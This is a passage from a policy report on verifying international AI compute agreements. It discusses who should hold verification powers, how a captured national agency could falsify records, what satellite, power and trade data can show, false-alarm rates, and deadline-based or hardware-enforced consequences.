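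Suppose the imagined country's own agency held all four powers over its 4,000-chip data centre. It would buy network taps from a state-owned company, store the only copy of the hashes, decide which hours to examine and receive any alarm. Even if the equipment worked perfectly, the ministry could tell the agency to avoid the hours when a favoured laboratory was training its model. Other countries would receive a report with valid signatures and no violations. The original problem would remain, and the cryptography would make the report look more convincing.

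Sharing only some of the powers with foreign inspectors may not be enough. If the inspectors chose the sample but the agency held the only copy of the hashes, the agency could replace a record and its hash together. If the inspectors received every alarm but the agency chose the sample, it might select only records that would not trigger one. If the agency controlled the taps or the signing keys, it could supply false records from the beginning.

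Some of these powers are much easier to share than others. Using public random numbers and sending each hash and alarm to a second address cost almost nothing. An outside copy is valuable even without the rest of the system, as WADA found when it compared altered data from the Moscow laboratory with a copy it already had. Device manufacture and key custody are harder to share. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting a chip's private key the main security issue in location attestation, since anyone who obtained the key could falsify the chip's location. A manufacturer that installs the keys and answers to one government is therefore a weak basis for a treaty.

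Export controls have the same weakness. If only the Commerce Department received the location results for exported chips, a chip in the wrong country could become another case it didn't publish. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence raises a similar problem because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the cloud service that receives the data.

### What outsiders can see for themselves

Outside observation needs less cooperation from the agency, but it usually supports much narrower conclusions.

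| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a building has the cooling equipment of a large data centre | What its chips compute | Nobody's in the inspected country |
| Electricity data | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Whether the computing is AI | Usually the power company's |
| Trade records | Which goods crossed a border, and who declared them | Where the goods went afterwards | A customs authority's |
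| Independent chip counts | Roughly how many chips have no known owner | Where those chips are | Makers and buyers that publish figures |

Satellites are best at detecting data centres whose cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s would fit into about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. However, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected if a government actively hid it. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

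Electricity data can reveal a large load but not its purpose. Training BLOOM, an early open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts. Many other commercial buildings draw as much. Even at 10 megawatts, a site could be a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. If the government also owns the power company, the data is no more independent than the agency's own records.

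Two countries usually keep trade records of the same shipment, so an exporter's figures can expose a gap in the importer's. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips far above what a region's declared data centres need. In the Megaspeed case, Malaysian import records cast doubt on the claim that Nvidia had stopped sales months earlier. But trade records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home, and they become less useful as China produces more of its own.

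Independent chip counts can give a rough upper limit on how large a secret cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not link to a specific company, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That limit is far too high to reassure a treaty partner, because a million H100s could complete the same training run in about seven hours.

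Intelligence agencies can combine all of these sources with intercepted messages and human informants. The IAEA has often learned of violations this way, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But a government may keep such evidence secret to protect its sources, so third countries have to take its word. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit states from interfering with each other's satellites and other national means of verification, or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Under that rule, a state that deliberately hid a data centre from satellites would violate the treaty even if it used the chips inside only for permitted work.

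### From evidence to action

An agency can have excellent evidence and do nothing with it. In the United States, the Commerce Department reportedly held back listings that an interagency committee had already approved. Rules can make such inaction harder by requiring automatic publication of findings, setting deadlines and fixing some consequences in advance, but each of these measures makes a false alarm more harmful.

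#### How many alarms would be false

According to the working draft on network taps, a mature system would screen millions of AI computations a day. If it screened two million, and hardware or software faults caused one compliant computation in a million to fail the check, there would be two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. Ten real violations would raise the total to 740, an increase that would look like ordinary variation.

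The draft proposes an agreed limit on the rate of some faults, and exceeding it would raise suspicion. In this example, a limit would detect large-scale cheating but not those ten violations. Someone would have to examine each alarm, and a captured agency could dismiss an inconvenient one as a malfunction, much as an analyst could blame a shortfall in electricity use on idle chips.

Repeating each failed check would filter out many random faults. A false record would fail again because its hash would still be in the verifier's files. A computation with a persistent software error would also fail again, so a repeated failure justifies an investigation but does not prove cheating. The system could keep the first failure confidential and publish the second automatically. Publication could still hurt an innocent company's reputation, so the notice should state only that a check failed twice and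 when an explanation is due.

#### Deadlines and preset consequences

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. A verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive access or require a temporary shutdown. The states enforcing the agreement could impose part of a penalty. A treaty could attach a deadline to each step. For example, the inspected country might have seven days to explain a repeated failure. If it gave no explanation by then, inspectors might automatically gain access to the site.

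Such deadlines would reduce what a government gains by delaying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that rules can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. The verifier would then need to prove only that the government had missed the deadline, not what it was hiding. But a deadline achieves little if an official still has to sign the penalty, as with BIS's deadlines for blocked end-use checks.

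The cost of a mistake rises steeply along this scale. A request for clarification might take an engineer a few days to answer. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, closing a data centre with 4,000 H100s for a week would cost about $1.3 million, and closing one with 100,000 would cost about $34 million. It therefore seems sensible to make inspections and requests for clarification automatic, but to require several governments to approve a shutdown unless the inspected country refuses access altogether.

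In theory, hardware could enforce a preset consequence without any official having to act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of normal performance when its licence expires. Inaction by the agency would then stop the operator's work instead of protecting it. A captured agency would keep renewing the licence, so other governments would need a say in renewals. That would give each of them some power over another country's computers, and if renewal required unanimity, one government could shut down a rival's lawful AI services by withholding its approval. Researchers have suggested sharing the power to disable chips among several countries, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would work.
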